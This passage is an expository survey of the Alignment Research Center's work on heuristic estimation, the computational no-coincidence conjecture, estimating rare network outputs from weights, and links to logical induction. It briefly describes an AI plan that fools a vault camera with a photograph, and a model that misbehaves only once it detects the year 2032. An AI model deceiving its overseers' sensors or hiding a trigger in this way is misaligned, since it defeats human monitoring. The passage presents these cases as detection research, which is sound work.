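The center's researchers say they agree well enough about which algorithms are mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. That seems fair for a research programme, and anyone can compare a particular algorithm's errors with those of sampling. But the general principle is not yet a mathematical statement that someone could prove or refute.

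### What a price reveals about reasons

A logical inductor's only input is a growing list of proved sentences from a program called a deductive process, so it has no separate input for arguments. Suppose the sentences are "C outputs 1 on input 1", "C outputs 1 on input 2" and so on, and each is proved some time after trading in it begins. If all of them are true, the price of the next one must rise towards $1, for the same reason as the price of the tickets on even bits.

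The price would rise in the same way if someone had obfuscated C. A price of 0.99 is a credence and does not explain why the sentence holds. We could look at the traders whose bets pushed the price up, and one of them might be following an argument that we can understand. But another might have profited just by betting that the run of ones would continue, without an argument for why it would.

Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about theories that assign probabilities to sentences, including logical induction. These theories mostly aim at coherence and at learning patterns from examples. A system based on one of them would not automatically raise its credence in the twin prime conjecture if shown the heuristic argument for it. Christiano and colleagues claim, without proof, that the system would eventually learn to trust such arguments after seeing them make good predictions.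 A logical inductor might do this through a trader that copies an estimator's outputs.

Learning to trust a type of argument in this way is an inductive update. Our credence in a new conclusion rises because earlier conclusions from the same type of argument turned out well, as we might trust a doctor with a good record whose reasoning we cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues see themselves in the same position, having noticed that a certain kind of reasoning works and now trying to find out what it is. They think that theories of induction could help set standards for judging a heuristic estimator but do not supply the estimator itself.

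### The camera and the diamond

Sometimes a correct prediction is not enough. In 2021, Christiano and Xu, with Ajeya Cotra, gave the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any plan the system might carry out. In all the training cases, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If the system then considers a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the model correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond.

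Checking the model's predictions against the footage will reveal no errors in either case, and a longer record of correct predictions won't help. But the model may well have predicted the picture by working out that there will be a photograph in front of the lens. If so, its internal calculations contain the information we want. Researchers use the term latent knowledge for information that a system uses internally but does not report.

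The hope is that an explanation of the model's normal behaviour would separate the two cases. Suppose we divide the picture into 100 patches, each of which matches a diamond with probability 1/2. If we presume the patches are independent, the probability that they all match is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In the training cases, an argument can explain the match by tracing all 100 patches back to a single quantity in the model that stands for a diamond in the vault. With the photograph, the patches all match again, but the calculation does not go through that quantity. An estimator given only the original argument should still assign this match an extremely low probability, which would warn us that the picture looks right for a different reason.

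According to the Alignment Research Center's 2026 account, nobody has turned the hope of detecting when a good result has the wrong cause into a precise conjecture, and the project is mostly on hold while the center works on explaining why networks perform well.

### Estimating a network's outputs from its weights

The center's recent experiments address the simpler question of whether a deductive estimate can be more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. Sampling is weakest on rare outputs. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests are unlikely to catch such a failure, but a change in circumstances could make it common.

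If we understand a network's structure, we may be able to estimate a very small probability from relatively few runs. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a network produces a dangerous output only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and we know from the network's structure that they are independent, so the probability of the dangerous output is 10⁻¹⁸. We would need around 10¹⁸ random runs to measure it directly but only about three million to measure the three conditions separately. We can multiply the three probabilities only because the conditions are independent. If they always held together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

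In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, with activation extrapolation, a more deductive method that fits a probability distribution to values inside the model. Both did better than naive sampling, and importance sampling did best.

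In 2025 the center reported methods that compete with sampling on some purely mathematical problems. One problem is to estimate how likely a random direction is to lie on the positive side of all k randomly chosen planes through the origin. The algorithm takes the planes one at a time, keeping a simple polynomial that approximates the combined condition so far, then calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. Similar methods work for estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

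In 2026 experiments, Wilson Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of random networks from their weights, without running them on any input. They tested networks 4 to 256 neurons wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five random seeds for each combination. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. They measured computation in arithmetic operations and scaled the errors so that sampling with N inputs has an average squared error of exactly 1/N.

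The best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude on networks with four hidden layers of width 256. Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads inputs more evenly than random draws do. It improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, a much smaller gain than the best versions of their algorithm achieved.

The advantage was largest for rare outputs. Wu and colleagues replaced the last non-linear step of the same kind of network with a threshold, which outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They gave the algorithm about as many operations as sampling with 5,695 inputs. For probabilities around 1 in 570,000, about 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, its typical error was under 30% of the true value. At that level, sampling would return 0 about 99 times out of 100 and otherwise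 an estimate at least 100 times too high. The algorithm still beat every other method they tried down to probabilities of nearly 1 in 57 million.

These comparisons at "equal cost" assume an optimised program that no one has written yet. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), which summarises the paper, notes that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised it for the hardware. The operation count also leaves out redundant operations that the current code performs but a better program could avoid.

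A bigger limitation is that the networks were random, and a random network has little behaviour to explain. The algorithm works because high-order cumulants are small in such networks. In a trained network some of them may be large, and an argument would have to specify which ones to track. Wu and colleagues took a small step towards training by using their estimates to train a network of width 8 to copy a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. In 2025 the center also reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training adjusts only the final set of weights.

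If training could produce obfuscated weights, which conceal the network's structure, nobody could find an explanation by studying the finished network. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. The center is willing to learn about the inputs from examples, since deduction cannot reveal how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. It still insists on a mechanistic analysis of the model, because training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has shaped the outside world in that way.

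Large models are far beyond any of these methods. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, says that if he gives OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 randomly generated mathematics problems, the only way to find out how often it solves them is to run it. His approach depends on two bets. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

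## Convergence, misleading arguments and truths without explanations

A heuristic estimate is always open to revision, so its usefulness depends on how it changes as more arguments are considered. For a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, Christiano and colleagues revised their estimate of the chance of a solution four times, and it moved only from 2.8% to 2.2%. The 2.8% is roughly a sum over a, the larger of the two numbers on the left. Each a contributes the number of fourth powers between a⁴ and 2a⁴, divided by a³. The smallest a that contributes is 6, which adds 1/216, or about 0.5%. The only fourth power between 6⁴ and 2 × 6⁴ is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 6⁴ = 1,105, which lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1,296. So there is no solution with a = 6, and the estimate drops by about half a percentage point.

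Later contributions shrink roughly as 0.19/a². If someone checks every a up to 2,000 and finds nothing, the remaining chance is about one in 10,000. The other corrections multiply that figure by factors close to 1, so the estimate stabilizes.

For n = 3 the contributions shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit, and the estimated chance of a solution is 1. The method predicts about one solution with a ≤ 100, two with a ≤ 10,000 and three with a ≤ 1,000,000. A search up to a million finds none. Under the method, that outcome had a probability of about 5%, so the search was only weak evidence against the estimate. The argument that every large solution comes from a smaller one then lowered the estimate from 1 to 0.

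### True arguments that mislead

The people who made these revisions were looking for whatever was relevant, whereas an advocate can choose which true facts to present. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and we know nothing else about them, so we estimate that A + B + C is 0. If A is 1 and the others are −1, a proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, although the true total is −1.

For some infinite sums there is no limit to the damage. Let f(x) be +1 or −1 for each whole number x, with no visible pattern, and let

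X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …

for some s between 1/2 and 1, say 2/3. If the signs behave like coin tosses, X has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.9, and anyone who adds up the terms in order will see the total settle. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and so do the negative ones. A deductive estimator with no reason to expect either sign counts each uncalculated term as 0, so its estimate is the total of the terms that people have calculated for it. Roughly 230 terms, all positive, bring the estimate to 10, more than five standard deviations from 0. An opponent can then use negative terms to drag it down to −10, and the two can go on like this forever without making a false statement.

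Finite sums have the same problem on a smaller scale. The sum of 10,000 unpredictable terms of +1 or −1 has a standard deviation of 100, but an advocate who presents only the positive terms can push the estimate to about 5,000.

Christiano and colleagues show that letting two advocates take turns does not solve the problem when one side's arguments are more efficient. Suppose f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that its average is still 0, and each side always presents its largest remaining term. The i-th positive term is near x = 3i and adds 2/(3i)ˢ, while the i-th negative term is near x = 1.5i and subtracts 1/(1.5i)ˢ. With s = 2/3, the i-th round adds a net 0.2/i^(2/3) or so. The estimate is about 5.5 after 1,000 rounds and 59 after a million, although the standard deviation of X is only 2.7.

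A provable bound does not guarantee that the estimate converges either. If the sum in the example with signs of +1 and −1 is cut off, so that values below −1 count as −1 and values above 1 count as 1, the result provably lies between −1 and 1. An advocate who presents about 155,000 negative terms brings their total to −100. The other terms would have to add up to more than 99 to change the result, which is over 50 standard deviations, so the estimator reasonably returns about −1. An opponent who then presents about 1.2 million positive terms brings the total to +100, and the estimate switches to about 1. The estimate can swing between −1 and 1 forever, whatever the true value.

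To guard against this, we would have to consider how the arguments were chosen. If we know that an advocate picked the argument with the strongest effect, the lack of a stronger one is evidence. A heuristic estimator cannot use that evidence, because its only inputs are the expression and the arguments. Christiano and colleagues think its estimates are still reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and that the problem affects only badly behaved quantities like these sums. They cannot yet say precisely which quantities are well behaved.

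They judge an estimator by whether a formal version of a convincing argument keeps its estimate roughly right, even if someone adds deliberately misleading arguments. For example, the estimated number of twin primes up to N should stay near 1.32 × N/ln²N, because any large revision would be a major discovery in number theory. If cherry-picked arguments could unsettle estimates of arbitrary quantities, they write, the whole project would be in doubt.

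### Prices that settle

A logical inductor's price for each sentence is guaranteed to approach a limit, whatever the order in which the deductive process publishes its proofs, because a trader could make unlimited profits from a price that kept swinging between two levels. A deductive process can delay publishing the positive terms of the sum for a long time, but it has to publish every theorem eventually, so the price of "the cut-off sum is above 0" will settle.

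The guarantee applies only to the limit. We could replace a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with any numbers, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days. So prices may mislead for an arbitrarily long time, and we can't tell from today's price how far it still has to move. Even in the limit, the price of a true sentence that has no proof settles strictly between 0 and 1.

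### Can a universal statement be true by coincidence?

Suppose that, beyond some point, p + 2 were composite for every prime p anyone checked. After enough cases, a sensible person would stop betting on new twin primes, despite the heuristic argument for them. Christiano and colleagues ask whether there would have to be an overlooked argument for why they stopped, or whether they could stop by coincidence.

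They call a statement φ heuristically implausible if, for every ε above 0, some set of arguments pushes its probability below ε and no further arguments can bring it back above ε. Otherwise φ is plausible. In symbols, φ is plausible when

inf_π sup_(π′ ⊇ π) G(φ | π′) > 0,

where π′ ranges over the sets of arguments that include π. An estimator is heuristically sound if every true statement is plausible, so that nobody can argue a truth down to 0 for good.

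Soundness requires only a probability above 0, but this is hard to achieve for universal statements. By default, the probability that φ(n) holds for every n is the product of the separate probabilities. If φ(n) has probability 1 − 1/n from n = 2 onwards, the product of the terms up to N is 1/N, which shrinks to 0. If the probability is 1 − 1/n², the product never falls below 1/2. So whenever a property that a program can check holds for every number, a sound estimator needs some argument that the chance of failure at n shrinks fast enough to keep the product above 0.

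Non-dogmatism avoids the difficulty. A non-dogmatic reasoner keeps some credence in every sentence that nobody has disproved, so its credence in a truth never reaches 0. Logical inductors are non-dogmatic even in the limit. Unless someone proves that there are infinitely many twin primes, a logical inductor's probability that there are only finitely many stays above 0, however good the heuristic argument against it. This allows for the sentence to be true for no reason. A deductive estimator gives the same sentence a probability of exactly 0. If the estimator is sound, this is a safe default, because if the sentence were true, there would be a counterargument to find. The Gaifman condition gives probability 0 to a universal statement failing while all its instances hold. It does not address whether a sentence can be true for no reason, since it ties the statement to its instances without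 requiring a reason for them.

An estimator can also be sound for other uninteresting reasons. One that always follows the longest argument is sound, because a longer argument can always make a true statement look plausible again. One that accepts inductive evidence is probably sound too, because a true universal statement has unlimited supporting instances. A third kind is sound because it always reserves some probability for an unnoticed relation, even if none exists. Christiano and colleagues are interested in deductive estimators that do none of these things. They think it would be difficult or impossible to prove that such an estimator is sound, because the proof would have to rule out coincidences, and they know of no technique that does so for even one universal sentence.

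They also consider how low the probability of a true sentence should be allowed to go. Some truths must get very low probabilities. If a binary number is completely random, an estimator can do no better than give probability 2⁻ᵏ to each possible string of the number's first k digits, including the correct one. They therefore suggest a minimum of ε × 2^(−|φ|), where |φ| is the sentence's length in bits. In a suitable code, the values of 2^(−|φ|) for all sentences add up to at most 1, so for a calibrated estimator the expected number of true sentences below the minimum is less than ε. With ε = 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that none falls below it.

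The evidence for soundness comes from the history of mathematics. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Below 100 the count is 13 to 11, and a remainder of 3 is more common among the primes up to N for almost every N. Nobody explained this for decades. The heuristic explanation is that the two remainders should be equally common among primes and powers of primes taken together. The square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so a remainder of 3 should be more common among the primes themselves. The only known proofs of this bias assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

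Christiano and colleagues think that most well-studied regularities have such an explanation. Based on a sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because without formal rules nobody can check how easily they would find arguments for false conjectures.

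### Sentences about the estimator, and consistency

Completeness is a stronger property than soundness. In its strictest form, it requires every true statement to have some argument that brings its probability as close to 1 as we like and keeps it there, whatever arguments we add later. A self-referential sentence like Gödel's rules this out. Let G* be the sentence "no argument can bring the probability of G* close to 1 and keep it there". If some argument could, G* would be false and its negation true. By completeness, another argument would then keep the probability of the negation close to 1. Given both arguments, the estimator would have to assign probabilities close to 1 to both G* and its negation, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up to 1. So no argument can keep the probability of G* close to 1, which means that G* is true and completeness fails.

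Christiano and colleagues state the result for a weaker kind of completeness, in which a truth can always be brought back to 1. They assume that if G* can always return to 1 for a sentence, the probability of the sentence's negation ends up at 0. That does not follow when the probability oscillates. The estimator that sides with the longest argument is useless but complete in this weak sense, because a longer argument can always bring any sentence back to 1.

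They know of no similar obstacle to soundness. A sound estimator may assign some probability to being unsound, and its probabilities for some self-referential sentences may never converge.

A harder case to judge is Con(ZFC), the statement that no proof from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, ends in a contradiction. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each independently had the same nonzero chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would. So if ZFC is consistent, a sound estimator needs a reason why it might be. One candidate is that the axioms describe a universe of sets that we can build in stages, starting with the empty set and repeatedly collecting all the subsets of what we have. We can define these stages within ZFC, but ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that one of them satisfies all the axioms.

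The other candidate is for the estimator to trust itself, treating evidence that a convincing argument exists as a reason to believe its conclusion. ZFC proves that for every finite set of its axioms, there is a proof in ZFC that the set is consistent. An estimator that trusted such proofs could conclude that each finite set is almost certainly consistent. Since there are only countably many such sets, it could then conclude that all of them are consistent, and hence that ZFC is. Christiano and colleagues call the consistency of strong axiom systems the best candidate for a counterexample to their view, but they think it is too early to decide without a definite estimator.

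They expect most unprovable truths to be more ordinary. Let f(n) be 0 or 1 for each n, with no structure, and consider the claim that for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1s. If the values behave like coin tosses, the chance that this ever fails is about 4 in 10²⁹. But a proof would need to use some structure in f, so the claim is probably true and unprovable. The short calculation showing that failure is so unlikely still explains why the claim is true.

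### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed the informal principle that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Suppose 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, which is 33 standard deviations above the expected 10%. Induction would lead us to expect the excess to continue, while Gowers's principle would lead us to expect a reason for the excess. If the excess continued for no reason, the inductive prediction would be correct and the principle would be false.

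Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Neyman, turns a version of this into a mathematical statement about reversible circuits. A circuit is reversible if each of its gates maps different inputs to different outputs, so that one can run it backwards. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

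- for every C with property P, there is a π whose length is polynomial in the size of C and for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

Property P, that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros, is the outrageous coincidence. For n = 20, the circuit acts on 60 bits and about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these has about a one in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such cases. The chance of none is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), or about 1 in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, each gate acting on three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 of these, so chance alone should not produce even one with property P. Some circuits do have the property, however, for an obvious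 reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has some reason for it that fits into a short string of advice.

The center's researchers tried simpler statements first. One was about circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could pass that test without an explanation by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Many ordinary random circuits are also constant, so the property is not surprising. According to the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the researchers had earlier studied graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce. With three groups of 10,000 points and each possible link between groups present with probability 1/100, one expects about a million triangles, and a count well above 10 million would be outrageous. They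 were able to prove a no-coincidence principle for these graphs, with a verifier that runs in linear time, but considered the proof uninteresting because graphs allow too few kinds of structure.

The 99% figure makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP, the claim that every unsatisfiable logical formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the two would be equivalent. To see why, take any circuit D with n input bits and build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit blocks x, y and z and flips every bit of z unless D(x) = 1. This circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. Most complexity theorists believe NP = coNP is false, and so do the center's researchers.

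The 99% requirement lets V accept a circuit for showing any structure that might lead to property P. For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ settings of those 2n bits matter, so the chance of property P is about 1/e, or 37%. V can accept all such circuits, including the 63% without the property, because they are a tiny share of random circuits. V therefore checks whether the property is plausible, as a heuristic estimator would, rather than whether it is proved.

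### Attempts to settle the conjecture

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. A refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, because if NP = coNP, some V could recognise property P exactly, and the conjecture would hold as long as the property is rare. The center's researchers think that if the conjecture is true, ZFC can probably neither prove nor refute it, because a proof would have to exclude the possibility that some circuit has property P by chance.

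A reader of the post argued that nobody could exhibit a proven counterexample. Such a counterexample would be an infinite family of circuits with property P and no short advice, but a proof that the circuits have P would have a fixed length and could itself serve as the advice. Neyman replied that this rules out only refutations that identify the family, and that someone might still show that every V fails on some circuit without saying which.

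The most substantial follow-up is *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), which starts from a slightly weaker form of the conjecture, in which the 99% refers only to random circuits without property P. Given a V that wrongly accepts 1% of those, one can translate the question "does V wrongly accept C?" into a new circuit f(C) that has property P exactly when the answer is no. If C has property P, both C and f(C) pass V's test, so a stricter verifier can require advice for both. If each round's added test catches half of the remaining errors, seven rounds reduce them from 1% to below 0.01%.

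This works only if there are translations for which the second test always catches at least some fixed share of the errors. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* calls this assumption reasonable, but one of the center's researchers replied that he saw no reason it should be true. Running times also grow quickly with each round, so the procedure does not lead to NP = coNP. The author suspects that the original conjecture is false, and according to one reply in the discussion of the 2025 post, many theoretical computer scientists agree.

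There is little evidence in favour. Neyman reports experiments in which the structure of small reversible circuits with property P was obvious at a glance, but he leaves open whether this holds for large ones. One critic in the discussion argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary, with no explanation shorter than checking them. Jacob Hilton answered that the principle allows for ordinary coincidences. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. The principle covers only coincidences that remain very unlikely after counting all the places where they could have occurred, which is why the conjecture uses a property as improbable as P.

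That answers the objection about arbitrary truths but gives no method for finding the reasons. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center, giving a personal view in 2026, still works on the assumption that such reasons exist, but concedes that the center does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding the structure and using it. The researcher thinks good examples in simple models of computation would be a big step forward, and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

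## Which results carry over between the frameworks

If mathematical regularities have reasons, an estimator that accounts for those reasons should predict well, and a trader could profit by betting on its predictions. A logical inductor's prices don't allow unlimited profits, so they should come to reflect the estimator's predictions. Christiano and colleagues expected something like this but gave no proof, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a theorem connecting the two frameworks. Both frameworks are defined precisely enough to work out much of what carries over. Arguments below that don't cite a paper are new derivations from those definitions, and no reviewer has checked them.

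### The trading criterion in full

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a market as a program that gives every sentence φ a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and assigns "true" to every sentence the deductive process has published by then.

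A trader's shares and cash have a total value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above. A trader is efficient if a program can write its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

A trader's holdings are valued by what they are worth in the plausible worlds, so a trader can profit from sentences that never pay out. Suppose the process has published "φ or ψ", but no proof will ever settle either φ or ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Together they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

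The number of shares a trader orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise a trader could profit at any price from a sentence that amounts to "this sentence's price is below 50 cents", by buying it below 50 cents and selling it at 50 or above. With continuous orders, a trader who switches from buying to selling must order nothing at some price in between.

### Prices checked against the six requirements

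Christiano and colleagues' requirements for a heuristic estimator concern G(Y | π), its estimate of Y given the argument π, but a logical inductor doesn't take arguments as input. The nearest substitute is the conditional price of φ given ψ, which is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices conditioned on ψ form a logical inductor for the deductive process with ψ added. So we could try to supply an argument by conditioning on its steps.

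Conditioning a logical inductor on the steps of a heuristic argument has no lasting effect. Most of the steps are calculations, and the result of a calculation is a theorem, so its price tends to $1 anyway. If on some day φ costs 65 cents, ψ costs 80 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 60 cents, conditioning on ψ raises the probability of φ from 65% to 75%. If ψ is a theorem, this difference shrinks to 0 as the price of ψ rises to $1. The one step that is not a calculation, the presumption of independence, is a rule for guessing rather than a sentence, so it has no price and can't be conditioned on.

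In logical induction, the rule about constants holds only in the limit. Each price is the probability of a sentence, so we need several prices to get an expected value. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, we can average the prices of "X is above 0", "X is above 0.1" and so on up to "X is above 0.9". If X is the constant 0.37, four of these ten sentences are true, so the average tends to 0.4 over time. With a hundred thresholds it tends to 0.37. On any particular day the average could be 0.9, whereas an estimator that satisfies the rule returns 0.37 from the start.

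Linearity also holds in the limit, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices are coherent. If φ and ψ provably exclude each other, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices. On an early day, φ might cost 30 cents, ψ 25 cents and "φ or ψ" 70 cents. Someone who buys the first two and sells the third makes a certain 15 cents, but this does not count as exploitation unless such opportunities keep recurring. An estimator, by contrast, has to satisfy linearity every time it is used.

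Each framework has an advantage in handling proofs. An estimator must take account of a proof as soon as π includes it, while a price may lag behind. If φ still costs 60 cents after the deductive process has published it, a buyer makes 40 cents a share, so the price must eventually close the gap, but there is no deadline. A price can also rise before a proof is found. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a slow program that always prints 0, 1 or 2. No proof covers all inputs at once, but running the program proves each case. The day-n price of "it prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" tends to $1 as n grows, even if the run takes far longer than n days. A deductive estimator cannot do this, because it would have to generalise from earlier cases.

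A logical inductor's prices stay between 0 and 1 on every day, which cumulant propagation does not guarantee for its estimates. These bounds do not conflict with Neyman's impossibility theorem for fast estimators, because a logical inductor satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs only in the limit.

Logical inductors satisfy the rule that irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate, but for an unhelpful reason. Each price converges, so new information of any kind can move it by more than a cent on only finitely many days. In the limit, conditioning on a theorem changes nothing, however relevant the theorem is.

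Repetition has no effect either, because the deductive process publishes a set, which does not record duplicates. The order of publication does matter, since two processes that publish the same theorems in different orders may lead to different prices on any given day. The limiting prices agree on sentences that the axioms prove or disprove, but the criterion gives no reason to expect agreement on the others.

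The presumption of independence carries over least well. Suppose that the axioms neither prove nor disprove φ or ψ, that each sentence has a limiting price of 10 cents, and that nobody knows of any relation between them. Coherence allows any limiting price from 0 to 10 cents for "φ and ψ". The presumption of independence gives 1 cent, but the trading criterion doesn't require that price. If the axioms prove or disprove each sentence, the limiting price of "φ and ψ" is the product of the other two, but only because each of them is $0 or $1.

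A logical inductor relies on frequencies over a long sequence instead of a presumption of independence. Let φ_n say that the digit of π at position 10ⁿ is a 7, and let ψ_n say the same about the next digit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a sequence of sentences looks random to every reasoner with as much computing time as the inductor, prices tend to the frequency with which the sentences are true. If both digits are 7s in 1% of cases, with no pattern that such a reasoner can detect, the price of "φ_n and ψ_n" on day n tends to 1 cent. This equals 10% of 10%, but the market has no rule that multiplies probabilities. If the two digits were always the same, the price would tend to 10 cents, even if nobody had explained why they matched. An estimator that presumed independence would return 1% in both cases until someone gave it an argument that the digits were related.

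A logical inductor can correct an oversight in a heuristic argument by learning from cases. For x near ten billion, the uncorrected method for prime pairs gives "x and x + 1 are both prime" a probability of about 0.19%. For any x above 2, a short proof refutes the sentence. A program can easily list such sentences for larger and larger x, so the probabilities a logical inductor gives them tend to 0, even if nobody points out that one of two neighbouring numbers is even.

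### An estimator that trades

A trader in a logical induction market can base its trades on an estimator's probabilities. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be sentences that a program can list efficiently, and let g be the estimator's probability for φ_n and p the market price of φ_n on day n. The trader buys g − p shares of φ_n if the price is below the estimate, or sells p − g shares if it is above. This order varies continuously with the price, as the logical induction criterion requires.

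Each share gains v − p, so the profit on the bet is (g − p)(v − p). Multiplying out gives

(g − p)(v − p) = ½[(v − p)² − (v − g)² + (g − p)²].

The first two terms are the squared errors of the price and of the estimate. So the trader makes money whenever the estimator is more accurate than the prices, and also when the two are equally accurate but disagree. When two equally accurate forecasts differ, their average has a smaller squared error than either one, and the trader earns this difference by pulling the price towards the average.

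The trader must also limit its losses. Let it start with $1, place one bet at a time, and multiply each order by a quarter of its current wealth. It can then never lose more than a quarter of what it has on one bet, so its wealth stays above 0. Let M be the total squared error of the prices on the bets it has placed, E the total squared error of the estimates, and S the total of (g − p)². Its wealth W then satisfies

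ln W ≥ (M − E)/8 + S/16.

To see this, let r be the profit from the formula above. Each bet multiplies wealth by 1 + r/4. For x between −½ and ½, ln(1 + x) is at least x − x², and r² is at most (g − p)². Summing over the bets gives the result.

Suppose the price stays at 50 cents for 1,000 bets while the estimator returns 70% each time, and 700 of the sentences are true. The trader's wealth rises 2.5% with each win and falls 2.5% with each loss, so $1 grows to about $16,000. The formula gives a lower bound of $1,800.

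This cannot continue against a logical inductor. The trader's losses are limited, so its wealth can never exceed some constant C. On the sentences the trader bets on, the total squared error of the prices, M, therefore exceeds the estimator's, E, by at most 8 ln C, however many bets there are. If the estimator is as accurate as the prices, the gaps between prices and estimates must shrink to 0, because S would otherwise grow without limit. This is a more exact version of Christiano and colleagues' claim that such a system would come to trust heuristic arguments, and it depends on several conditions.

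One condition is that a program must produce both the estimate and the arguments behind it in polynomial time. An estimator does not look for its own arguments, so the trader must contain them or generate them quickly. If a single argument covers the whole sequence, the trader's program can include it. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the result holds for every fixed argument, including those nobody has thought of yet. It does not hold for a sequence in which each new sentence requires a new insight.

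The deductive process must also settle the sentences, so that the trader can collect its winnings before betting again. If a proof of φ_n takes 2ⁿ days, the bets will be very far apart, and the result will apply only to the few sentences on which this trader bets. Other traders could start elsewhere or choose sentences by other efficient rules. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the prices of efficiently listed theorems tend to $1 by using a trader that waits for a large gap.

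The result fails for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. A deductive estimator gives probability 0 to the claim that there are only finitely many twin primes. Suppose the claim is one of these sentences, a share in it costs 5 cents, and a trader who copies the estimator sells one share every day. After 100 days the trader has collected $5, but in some plausible world it owes $100. It cannot keep selling without risking unlimited losses, so it cannot push the price to 0. This is consistent with the inductor's non-dogmatism, but it means that the price does not converge to the estimator's probability.

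Garrabrant and colleagues compare the learning process to G. H. Hardy's relationship with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced striking results, often without rigorous proofs. Hardy checked these results and, after confirming enough of them, came to trust the ones he could not yet prove. Every claim in the analogy is true, but the estimator-copying trader extends the idea to a source that gives probabilities and is sometimes wrong.

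The same mechanism would work for the random models that number theorists already use. Harald Cramér's model, for instance, treats the primes as a random set that includes each whole number x above 1 with probability 1/ln x. Christiano and colleagues find such models unsatisfying because each one covers a narrow range of questions and mathematicians decide informally when it applies. They also note that a more flexible model could support any conclusion if an argument may prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property. In a market, a trader that relied on a badly chosen property would lose money and then have little effect on prices, but only where there is a long record of settled bets.

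### One sentence or one date

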